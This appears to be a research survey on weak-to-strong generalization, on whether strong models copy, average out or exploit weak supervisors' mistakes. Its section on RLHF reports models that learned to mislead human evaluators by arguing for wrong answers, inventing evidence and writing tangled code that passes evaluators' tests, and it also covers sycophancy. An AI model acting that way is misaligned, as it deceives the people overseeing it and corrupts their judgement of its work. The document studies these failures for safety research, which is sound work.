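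They also describe a student that would not improve on its supervisor. A classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". Similarly, a superhuman model might contain a good model of its human supervisors. Robustness would then fail, because the model could label two similar items differently whenever people would. Expansion might also fail, because people often hold on to a misconception however someone words the question, in which case most neighbours of a mislabelled item would be mislabelled too.

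Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gain geometrically. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and training minimises the average squared error. The student can choose among a set of functions that is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. The set contains the truth, but the supervisor may lie outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. Seen from that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth are at least 90 degrees apart, so a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives

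$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's after training. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. In tests on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties, the student improved on the supervisor by almost exactly the misfit. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, making the one with the poorer representation the student, the student instead did worse than its supervisor by an amount that matched the misfit, because disagreeing with a supervisor only helps a student that can represent the truth.

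The assumption that the supervisor lies outside the student's set fails when the supervisor is easy to copy. If the student can represent both the supervisor's function and the truth, the point in its set nearest the supervisor is the supervisor itself. The misfit is then zero, so the theorem still holds but guarantees no gain.

The inequality does not hold for counts of yes/no disagreements. For example, the student in the earlier table disagreed with its supervisor on 19 items but gained only 5 points. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification by measuring misfit with the cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student average several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models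 grows.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the explanation in the training data. They distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong student can use. When items contain both, the supervisor labels them reliably from the easy pattern, and the student can learn what the hard pattern means from those labels. The student can then label items that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor is often wrong.

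Suppose that some programs in a code review dataset crash visibly and also have a subtle security flaw. Reviewers reject them because of the crash, but a strong student may learn that rejected programs often have the flaw, and then reject flawed programs that don't crash. The number of programs with both problems limits this learning, however large the whole dataset is. In a synthetic test by Shin and colleagues, a student with very few such overlapping items learned the hard pattern poorly and sometimes did worse on the easy one. As the share of overlapping items rose, its accuracy approached that of a model trained on correct labels.

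This account assumes that labels on the hard-only items are too unreliable to teach the student anything. That assumption fails when the supervisor's errors are easy to copy. If reviewers consistently approve flawed programs that have tidy comments, their mistakes form a pattern, and the student may learn to approve code because its comments are tidy. The method Shin and colleagues use to find overlapping items could also fail in this case, because it identifies hard-only items by the supervisor's low confidence, and people are often confident in their misconceptions.

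### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. One would expect the opposite if the models found each other's errors harder to reproduce as they improved.

Raw agreement is a poor way to study this, because accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of items. For two models at 50 percent, the figure is only 50. An established measure called error consistency corrects for this:

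$$k=\frac{c_\text{obs}-c_\text{exp}}{1-c_\text{exp}}$$

In this formula, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. In the earlier table, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.81 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60, so *k* is about 0.53. The student was wrong on 60 percent of the items its supervisor got wrong, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Correcting for chance would also make the decline in copying among larger students easier to interpret. If a student's accuracy rose from 75 to 85 percent, its chance agreement with the supervisor's mistakes would fall from 25 to 15 percent without any change in copying.

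Goel and colleagues extended the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 language models available by early 2025, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that models with a shared origin would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

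This is consistent with the finding that larger students copy less, because as models get larger they can become less like small models and more like each other. Burns and colleagues compared increasingly large students with much weaker supervisors, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability that had not trained on each other's labels.

Weak-to-strong training seems to be less effective when the supervisor and student make similar mistakes. In the experiments on 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues measured how similar each supervisor and student were before the student trained on the weak labels. The more similar they were, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for those reduced the correlation to −0.35. The evidence is also only correlational, because nobody has a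 good way to make a model's mistakes less similar without harming its abilities. These runs also don't show whether copying declines with student size in open models, since all the students were about the same size.

A model's similarity to other models is also weak evidence about its similarity to people. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans. If the same is true of language models, a stronger model might share more of its human supervisors' mistakes before it trains on any of their labels.

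## What happens when the supervisor's errors are easy to copy?

When a student can easily predict its supervisor's mistakes, naive finetuning teaches it those mistakes, and it loses most or all of its gain over the supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested this in three experiments. Two used artificial supervisors, and the third used a small model's labels but made them trivial to copy. Later researchers have studied supervisors whose mistakes follow a pattern because their training data was biased, and have worked out in theory which mistakes a student copies.

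### Errors the student can reproduce exactly

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers instead of finetuning a language model. They ran the science questions in SciQ through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, which gave them a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. Each classifier learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

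The supervisors used only the first *k* features, while the student had access to all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features a weight of zero. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 items with correct labels, then gave yes/no labels to another 13,000 items for the student to train on.

The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on test items much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement was still below 100 percent, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

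For comparison, the team also trained students on equally accurate labels whose errors came from flipping correct labels at random. These students became much more accurate than their labels, because random mistakes average out. If each label is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority among eleven labels on near-identical items is right about 99 percent of the time. A linear classifier pools evidence across the dataset in a similar way. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are unrelated to the question, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every item. With a simulatable supervisor, the most likely label is instead the supervisor's answer, whether or not it is correct.

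The team also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the noise and learned the 300-feature classifier, including all its mistakes.

This result makes PGR harder to interpret. Suppose a supervisor is 80 percent accurate, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student copies the supervisor perfectly, so PGR is 0. Flipping 10 percent of the supervisor's labels at random lowers their accuracy to 74 percent. A student that averages out the flips still scores 80 percent, but PGR is now 6/16, or about 0.38. PGR rose only because the labels got worse. Human labels contain careless slips as well as shared misconceptions, so a student could achieve a fairly high PGR by removing the slips while repeating every misconception.

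Deliberately adding noise doesn't solve the problem either. When Burns and colleagues added it to the labels of real small models, the students matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but were no more accurate by the end. The linear experiment suggests this is because noise obscures a pattern only until the student has enough data to average it out.

### Which errors does a student inherit?

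Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of why equally accurate supervisors can be worth very different amounts to a student. Like Charikar and colleagues, they consider numerical answers and squared error, but their student is a linear learner on fixed features. In the simplest case, training again takes the student to the function nearest its labels that it can represent. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can represent, *E*<sub>in</sub>, and a part that it can't, *E*<sub>out</sub>:

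$$\text{supervisor's error}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student's error}=A+E_{\text{in}}$$

*A* is the error the student would have even if it trained on correct labels. The student inherits all of *E*<sub>in</sub> and none of *E*<sub>out</sub>, so its gain is *E*<sub>out</sub> − *A*. If the student can represent the truth, *A* is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the larger component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. The figures fit an error with components of 4 and 1, and *A* equal to 2. In the worse case, the student is less accurate than the weak labels it learned from.

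The SciQ experiment used classification instead of squared error, but the same reasoning roughly explains it. A supervisor that uses a subset of the student's features makes only mistakes that the student can represent, so *E*<sub>out</sub> is zero and the student can't improve on the supervisor. Random flips follow no combination of features, so with enough data nearly all of the error is in *E*<sub>out</sub>. A superhuman model that could represent every human misconception would be like the SciQ student with the larger set of features.

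Nobody can determine this split from the weak labels. Li and Cai construct two possible versions of the truth that are consistent with the same inputs, two supervisors and trained students. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 unit higher than the supervisor's under one version and 3 units lower under the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data would not distinguish these cases. Correct labels would, and researchers running today's experiments have them, but people supervising a superhuman model would have few or none on the questions they care about most.

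It is less clear how much this matters for real models. Li and Cai simulated supervisors and measured the rank correlation between their accuracy and their value to a student. The correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and only 0.34 when they were structured. But all of their experiments are synthetic, and they leave to future work whether accuracy is as poor a guide in practice. The closest evidence from language models comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that students gain less from supervisors whose mistakes resemble their own, though the correlation was modest after controlling for accuracy.

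### The same error rate with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues also varied the pattern of mistakes on their language tasks. For each dataset they took a small model's error rate and made several other sets of labels with exactly that rate, by starting from the correct labels and choosing which ones to flip. They flipped:

- random items;
- the items with the longest prompts;
- the items with the shortest prompts;
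- the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident;
- the items on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct.

Together with the small model's own labels, this made six equally accurate supervisors, but PGR varied greatly between them. The accuracy of the weak labels, usually the only thing researchers report about a supervisor, is therefore a poor predictor of how well a student will do.

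The type of error also affected how agreement between student and supervisor changed during training. With a small model's real mistakes, the student often generalized well for a while before learning the mistakes. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, the student began to overfit much sooner. With random mistakes, generalization often improved throughout training, because the student learned the signal in the labels without learning the errors.

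The timing matters to anyone who hopes to stop training before the student starts copying the supervisor's errors, because the easier those errors are to learn, the less time the student spends being more accurate than its labels.

The prompt-length errors also show that a student can copy errors without losing knowledge. It can fit those labels with the rule "give the correct answer, but reverse it if the prompt is long", which requires it to compute the correct answer to the long prompts too. Its accuracy would match the supervisor's and its PGR would be 0, the same score as a student with no more knowledge than its supervisor.

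None of these artificial patterns is a good model of human error. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors that still let the student generalize well, such as random ones, but that these are very unlike the errors that matter for supervising superhuman models. A human reviewer who finds a long program confusing will not reliably give the opposite of the right answer. The experiment gives better evidence that error patterns matter than about which pattern to expect.

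### Printing the supervisor's answer in the prompt

The remaining experiment made copying as easy as possible. Burns and colleagues added "I think this is {weak_label}. What do you think?" to the end of every prompt, where {weak_label} was "correct" or "incorrect", depending on the small model's prediction. The student could then repeat its supervisor's answer from the prompt instead of having to predict the supervisor's mistakes from the question.

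Weak-to-strong generalization almost vanished:

| Average PGR | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss rewards a student for sticking to its own predictions. It lost about 94 percent of its benefit here, probably because a student that has begun to copy its supervisor makes the same predictions, so the extra reward reinforces the copied answers. It still did better than naive finetuning, with worthwhile gains on several tasks. The spread of 0.108 is more than twice the average, so the average is a poor predictor of the result on any single task.

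This is strong evidence that the original results depend on copying being difficult. The questions, the labels and the students' pretrained knowledge were the same as before, and the added sentence gave the students no information about the truth beyond what was in the weak labels, but it removed almost all of the gain. Finetuning is therefore not guaranteed to bring out what a strong student knows. If a superhuman model could reproduce human judgements as easily as a word in its prompt, naive finetuning on human labels would produce human-level answers, as the imitation saliency argument predicts.

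However, a printed label is far easier to copy than a person's judgement. It gives the supervisor's yes/no answer exactly and is present in both training and testing. A superhuman model would usually have to predict a labeller's answer from the question alone. Even Centaur, which was finetuned on people's choices, does this imperfectly. Mistakes that no model can predict would tend to average out.

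In the top row of the earlier toy calculation, a human simulator needed about 230 labels to cancel the truth's head start of 100 bits. A rule that matches every label would need only about 140. The head start would also be much smaller than 100 bits, because a language model needs hardly any new machinery to repeat a word from its prompt but might need a good deal to simulate a labeller's reasoning.

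The wording may have contributed too. "I think this is correct" reads like an opinion from the other speaker in a conversation, and models pretrained on human text may already tend to go along with stated opinions. Removing the sentence at test time would help show what the students had learned. If their accuracy recovered, they had only learned to rely on the printed answer and could still judge the question without it.

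The experiment puts a limit on the effect but doesn't estimate its size for human supervisors. They are presumably easier to copy than the supervisors in the original tasks, where PGR was about 0.2, and harder to copy than those in the modified tasks, where it was close to zero. A more informative experiment would vary the ease of copying, for instance by printing an answer that matches the supervisor's in only 60, 70 or 80 percent of prompts. Researchers could then compare the match rate at which PGR collapses with how accurately models predict real labellers' answers.

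### Supervisors misled by the background

Supervisors can also learn a simple pattern of mistakes from their training data. For example, in a dataset of bird photographs called Waterbirds, 95 percent of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. A classifier trained on them may learn to rely partly on the background, and then mislabel a duck standing in a field. Researchers call such a misleading association a spurious correlation, and call the images that don't fit it the minority group.

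Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors of this kind on Waterbirds and three other image datasets. Age was correlated with gender in one of the others, cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor scenes in another, and nine types of object with particular backgrounds in the third. Images that broke the correlation made up 0 to 5 percent of the original training images. They paired five pretrained image models in ten combinations, kept the models' features fixed and trained only the final classification layer. The test images were balanced between the groups, so a model that relied on the correlation would score badly.

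They varied the minority's share separately in the labelled images used to train the supervisor and in the images that the supervisor labelled for the student. When both sets had the original, heavily biased mix, the students outperformed their supervisors on average in all four datasets. As the minority's share of the student's images rose to a half, this gain shrank in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair, although more balanced images would seem likely to increase it. On the three datasets with a clearly defined worst-performing group, the gain in that group's accuracy shrank in 22 of 30 combinations.

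A likely explanation is that a biased supervisor tends to mislabel minority images, so each one the researchers added gave the student another example of the mistake. With a supervisor trained on balanced images, extra minority images instead increased the gain in 36 of the 40 combinations. The counts overstate the independent evidence because the ten pairs share five models, but the contrast between the two kinds of supervisor is clear.

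Liu and colleagues also derive the effect for a regression problem. If the student has plenty of unlabelled data, and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, their result reduces to

$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;(p-1)+D\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2-(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right]$$

The minority's share is η<sub>ℓ</sub> in the supervisor's labelled data, η<sub>u</sub> in the student's data and η<sub>t</sub> in the test data. *D* measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features, and *p*, which is at least 2, measures how many dimensions the supervisor uses to tell them apart. The first term is the student's benefit from a more compact representation. The last term is a penalty for any mismatch between the two training sets.

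Suppose the minority makes up 40 percent of the supervisor's data, 10 percent of the student's and 50 percent of the test data. The bracket is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the student does worse than its supervisor whenever *D* is greater than 12.5(*p* − 1). More unlabelled data can't prevent this. If the minority's share is the same in both training sets, the penalty is zero and the student always gains.

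The theory assumes that both models could represent the truth perfectly and that the supervisor makes mistakes only because it has too few labelled examples. That may describe a hurried reviewer, but it doesn't describe one who is incapable of understanding the work. The supervisor's mistakes are also less predictable than a printed label, which may be why students kept some of their gain in many of these experiments.

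Liu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by retraining each student on the items about which it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less severely. This improved average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 cases, with an average gain of 4 to 12 percent depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds it also beat the auxiliary confidence loss. When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, the confident items came almost exclusively from the majority group, and their weak labels were nearly always right. The method therefore worked partly by discarding images that the supervisor tended to get wrong. It would help less if the student had learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes with confidence.

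*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) provides some evidence of the same kind from language models. The researchers deliberately corrupted part of the weak model's training data from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between AI replies. The more data they corrupted, the more the weak model preferred harmful replies. The strong model, trained on the weak model's judgements with a method called CW-PO, was robust to mild noise but learned the bias when the corruption was severe. The test shows that a strong language model can inherit a systematic preference from a weaker one, but because the corruption was deliberate, it doesn't show how often human labellers would pass on theirs.

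## Do human errors behave like the errors of weak models?

There is little direct evidence either way. Burns and colleagues warned that people supervising superhuman models may make different kinds of mistakes than small models do, and suggested testing other supervisors, such as third-grade children (aged eight or nine). Neither they nor the later studies discussed below ran that test. The closest experiments used adults working under time pressure. A strong model trained on the adults' work did not repeat some of their mistakes. Other mistakes were so regular that two simple software tests predicted people's verdicts almost as well as another person did.

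### What a check with children would need

Children would be suitable weak supervisors because they are limited by ability. A nine-year-old can't solve a final-year physics problem however much time she has, just as an adult may be unable to check a superhuman model's work. Researchers would choose questions with known answers, including some that children can answer correctly, and train a strong student model on the children's labels.

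They would also need a small model that is as accurate as the children on the same questions and a second student trained on that model's labels, because equally accurate supervisors can produce very different PGRs. If the two students had similar PGRs and repeated a similar share of their supervisors' mistakes, the small model would be a good substitute for a child.

A child might still be a poor substitute for an adult. Adults wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model may find an adult's misconceptions easier to predict than a child's. A good result with children could therefore understate the problem of imitation saliency.

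### Copying, exploiting and averaging out

A supervisor's mistakes can affect a model in several ways that are easy to confuse. A code reviewer, for example, might tend to approve broken programs with tidy comments, and also press the wrong button now and then.

- **Copying:** a model that learns to judge programs from the reviewer's verdicts also approves broken programs with tidy comments.
- **Exploiting:** a model that learns to write programs the reviewer will approve puts tidy comments on broken code. It may be able to tell perfectly well that the code is broken.
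- **Averaging out:** the wrong button presses have nothing to do with the programs, so with enough data they have little influence on either model.

When a student copies its supervisor's mistakes, its agreement with those mistakes rises. When it exploits them, the supervisor's approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy. When it averages them out, it becomes more accurate than its labels, but this can also happen because the student is unable to fit a systematic mistake.

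Standard weak-to-strong experiments can't show whether a student would exploit its supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor labels a fixed set of items and never reacts to what the student produces. A student with a PGR of 1 on such a test might still learn to mislead the same supervisor if later training rewarded it for approval. Imitation saliency is relevant to both dangers because a model that can predict its supervisor's mistakes is better able to copy and exploit them.

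### Hurried people writing answers

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) comes closest to a weak-to-strong experiment with real people. It studies flawed demonstrations, which are written answers for the model to imitate, and flawed comparisons, in which the supervisor chooses the better of two answers. Most of the supervisors were small language models. Only one experiment used people, who were recruited online and given a time limit.

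In the small-model experiments, models with 2 or 7 billion parameters wrote demonstrations for models with 7 or 70 billion, on mathematics, database queries and general instructions. The students outperformed their supervisors on every task, but did much worse than the same models trained on correct demonstrations. Ye and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the students copying their supervisors' errors.

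They then trained the students on the small models' comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of RLHF, which added little or nothing. Letting a student move far from its starting point during this training lowered its accuracy, but helped when the comparisons were always correct. This suggests exploiting, in which the student learned to produce answers that the small model ranked higher but that were no better.

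For the human experiment, workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each without looking anything up. Ye and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these answers. Their method, iterative label refinement, trains one copy of the model on each half of the data and has each copy write new answers for the half it has not seen. Workers then spent up to a minute comparing each new answer with the existing one. If they preferred the new answer, it could replace the old one, up to a tenth of the dataset per round. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch on the updated data.

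In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20 percent of the instructions. For example, one person had explained "random forest" as a kind of natural forest missing from maps, while the model correctly described it as a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. So a strong model can outdo the hurried people it learned from, at least on some questions, but it did not do so consistently. Workers were more confident overall when they chose the human answer. The task has no answer key, so the evidence rests on the preferences of workers and of GPT-4o, which served as the judge.

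The random forest mistake probably disappeared because only one person made it. Each worker answered 15 instructions, about 1.5 percent of the dataset, so no individual's misunderstanding could affect much of the training. A small model that labels a whole dataset repeats the same kinds of errors throughout it. Ye and colleagues expect hurried people to make systematic errors too, because of faulty reasoning or social biases, but they did not measure this.

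Human comparisons were much more useful than those of small models. The results most resembled those of a simulation with flawed demonstrations but entirely correct comparisons. Ye and colleagues suggest that these answers are easy to compare even under time pressure. At least in this experiment, using small models in place of people underestimated how useful human comparisons would be. Lightly restrained DPO still improved quickly and then stalled, which may be a mild case of exploiting.

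A time limit is also different from a limit on ability, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Most of these workers could probably have corrected their mistakes with ten more minutes and a search engine. Someone supervising a superhuman model might still make the same mistake after a week of work.

### Training on wrong answers

Copying errors could in principle leave a model worse at a task than it was before finetuning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) says that erroneous human supervision can do this, citing *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025). The experiment in that second paper did find a drop below the base model, but it did not use human labels in the usual sense.

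Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from educational and quiz websites. Language models had extracted and rewritten the answers, and nobody had checked them. According to one figure in the paper, more than half of the answers were wrong, but GPT-4o judged about 56 percent correct. The table gives each model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

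| Model | Before finetuning | Unchecked answers | Answers GPT-4o judged correct | GPT-4o's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

All three models became worse after training on the unchecked answers. Wrong answers probably explain much of the damage, since training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions gave much better results. But they may not explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.4 to 77.4 even with GPT-4o's answers, compared with 59.5 with the unchecked ones. Finetuning may have disrupted how the model worked through problems, whether or not the answers were right.

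The experiment therefore shows that flawed answers can do harm and that their errors do not always average out, but it is weak evidence that models copy those errors. Wang and colleagues compared overall scores, so they did not establish whether the models repeated particular kinds of mistakes from the training data. Language models had also rewritten the answers, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes were originally human.

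### People who approve wrong answers

The main evidence that models learn to exploit human evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' work before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could consult the story and the model's argument. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

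| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but the models were barely more accurate. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full test set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled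 people far less.

This is exploiting human errors rather than copying them, because the models learned to produce work that people would misjudge. However, the evaluators gave no feedback during training. The models learned to satisfy automatic rewards, and the work that satisfied them also misled people.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how realistic the training was. They report that the reward models for the story task never saw the stories, and that the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, this cutoff removed the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

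Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and room to reason step by step, using the reward model based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept their other changes but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They reran only this one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

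In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning, and that withholding the story imitates a person who has no time to read it. The second point is partly persuasive, since weak supervisors by definition can't check everything. But a superhuman model would have information that its supervisor lacked. In the original story experiments, neither the model nor the reward model had enough information, and in the corrected run both did.

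The programming experiment comes closer to the case that matters. The reward depended on only two easy tests, and most problems fitted within the model's input limit. About a third were too long, however, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs. The human study is therefore good evidence that people can be misled by the outputs of models trained against a flawed reward, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs.

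### Going along with what the user believes

Models can also change their answers to match a person's opinion, which is known as sycophancy. In a stress test by Canavan and colleagues, a sentence attributing one of two answers to a professor lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods of getting true answers from a model. The model had only been pretrained, so it could not have learned this deference from raters' approval. Sycophancy can also be a form of exploiting, if a model learns that people reward answers they already agree with. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because they already agreed with them.

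This supports the idea that a model can represent someone's belief and give it in place of the truth. But the prompt stated the belief, much like the experiment that printed the supervisor's answer. A professor's opinion is also normally some evidence about mathematics. The imitation saliency argument requires the model to infer a misconception that nobody has stated. Researchers could test this by describing the user without giving an opinion, then checking whether the model's answers shift towards mistakes that such a person would typically make.

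### How regular were people's mistakes?

Wen and colleagues' programming data offers a way to estimate how far people share their mistakes. One evaluator's verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs actually worked. If evaluators' mistakes were unrelated once you knew whether a program worked, the correlation between two evaluators would be about

$$0.49\times0.49\approx0.24$$

The actual figure was 0.63, so evaluators tended to be wrong about the same programs. Their verdicts also had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests, so those tests predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did. This is probably because evaluators relied on simple tests of their own, writing an average of 2.4 per program in a pilot study. A strong student model could easily learn such a pattern. But the evaluators were ten students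 with similar training, and a more varied group might share fewer mistakes.

The story task shows that training a model can make human mistakes more systematic. After the model had trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5 percent. Guessing between two answers would give 50 percent, so random mistakes can't explain the result. The model's arguments drew evaluators towards wrong answers, so the pattern of their mistakes depended partly on the model they were judging.

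Neither Wen and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues compared people's mistakes with a small model's on the same items, so it is still unclear whether people's are more systematic. The answer may well depend on the task. Many people writing short answers probably make more varied mistakes than one small model would, while people checking programs with the same few tests may be just as predictable as the model. Researchers could compare the two directly by collecting labels from several people and several small models for the same questions, then calculating error consistency, the chance-corrected measure that Goel and colleagues used to compare models.

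## Can a training method stop the student from copying?

Several methods reduce copying on particular tasks, but none does so reliably. Most rely on the strong student's existing tendencies, so they help when those tendencies favour the truth and can do harm when they don't. The best-known method, the auxiliary confidence loss, keeps the weak labels but lets the student's own predictions override them. Other methods avoid weak labels on the hard task, either by training on easy examples that people can label correctly or by searching for what the model already represents as true.

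### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

Naive finetuning pulls the student's prediction on each item towards the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues tested in the original experiments, pulls it towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

Here *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the supervisor's probability of "yes". The student's answer, *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*), is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's answer counts, and when α is zero the method is naive finetuning.

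Suppose that α is 0.75 and the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.2. If the student leans towards yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. If the student leans towards no, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. At this weight the target always favors the answer the student leans towards, however confident the supervisor is.

The weak labels therefore steer the student mostly early in training. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. In the example, the target for a student that leans towards yes stays below one half until α reaches 0.375, a tenth of the way through training. After that, the weak label only affects how far the target is above one half. At α = 0.75, the target would have been 0.975 instead of 0.80 if the supervisor had agreed with the student and given yes a probability of 0.9.

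A student could keep this loss low by answering yes to everything. To prevent that, the team reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the items counted as yes. This suited their datasets, which had equal numbers of yes and no answers. With other data, researchers would have to estimate the right share from the weak labels, and the approach is impractical for tasks with many possible answers. The adjustment made little difference in most settings but a significant difference in a few.

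### Results on closed and open models

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. On many datasets the student came close to its strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues also found that students trained with this loss agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it was trained on.

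The benefit depended on a large gap between the models. Smaller students did slightly worse than under naive finetuning, and the loss helped little or hurt when student and supervisor were close in size. The loss also failed on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

The team got better results on chess with bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising as the final student got larger, whereas it had flattened with naive finetuning. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference data.

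Standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as penalising large weights or updating only a small part of the model, did not significantly improve results. Burns and colleagues note that these methods could help more when the student can fit the weak labels well. Today's students fit them poorly, so the experiments may understate the benefit of methods that mainly prevent copying.

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with the Qwen supervisor and Llama student from its replication. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1 percent of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which also account for the size of each difference, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The confidence loss must have done worse by comparatively large margins on the remaining datasets.

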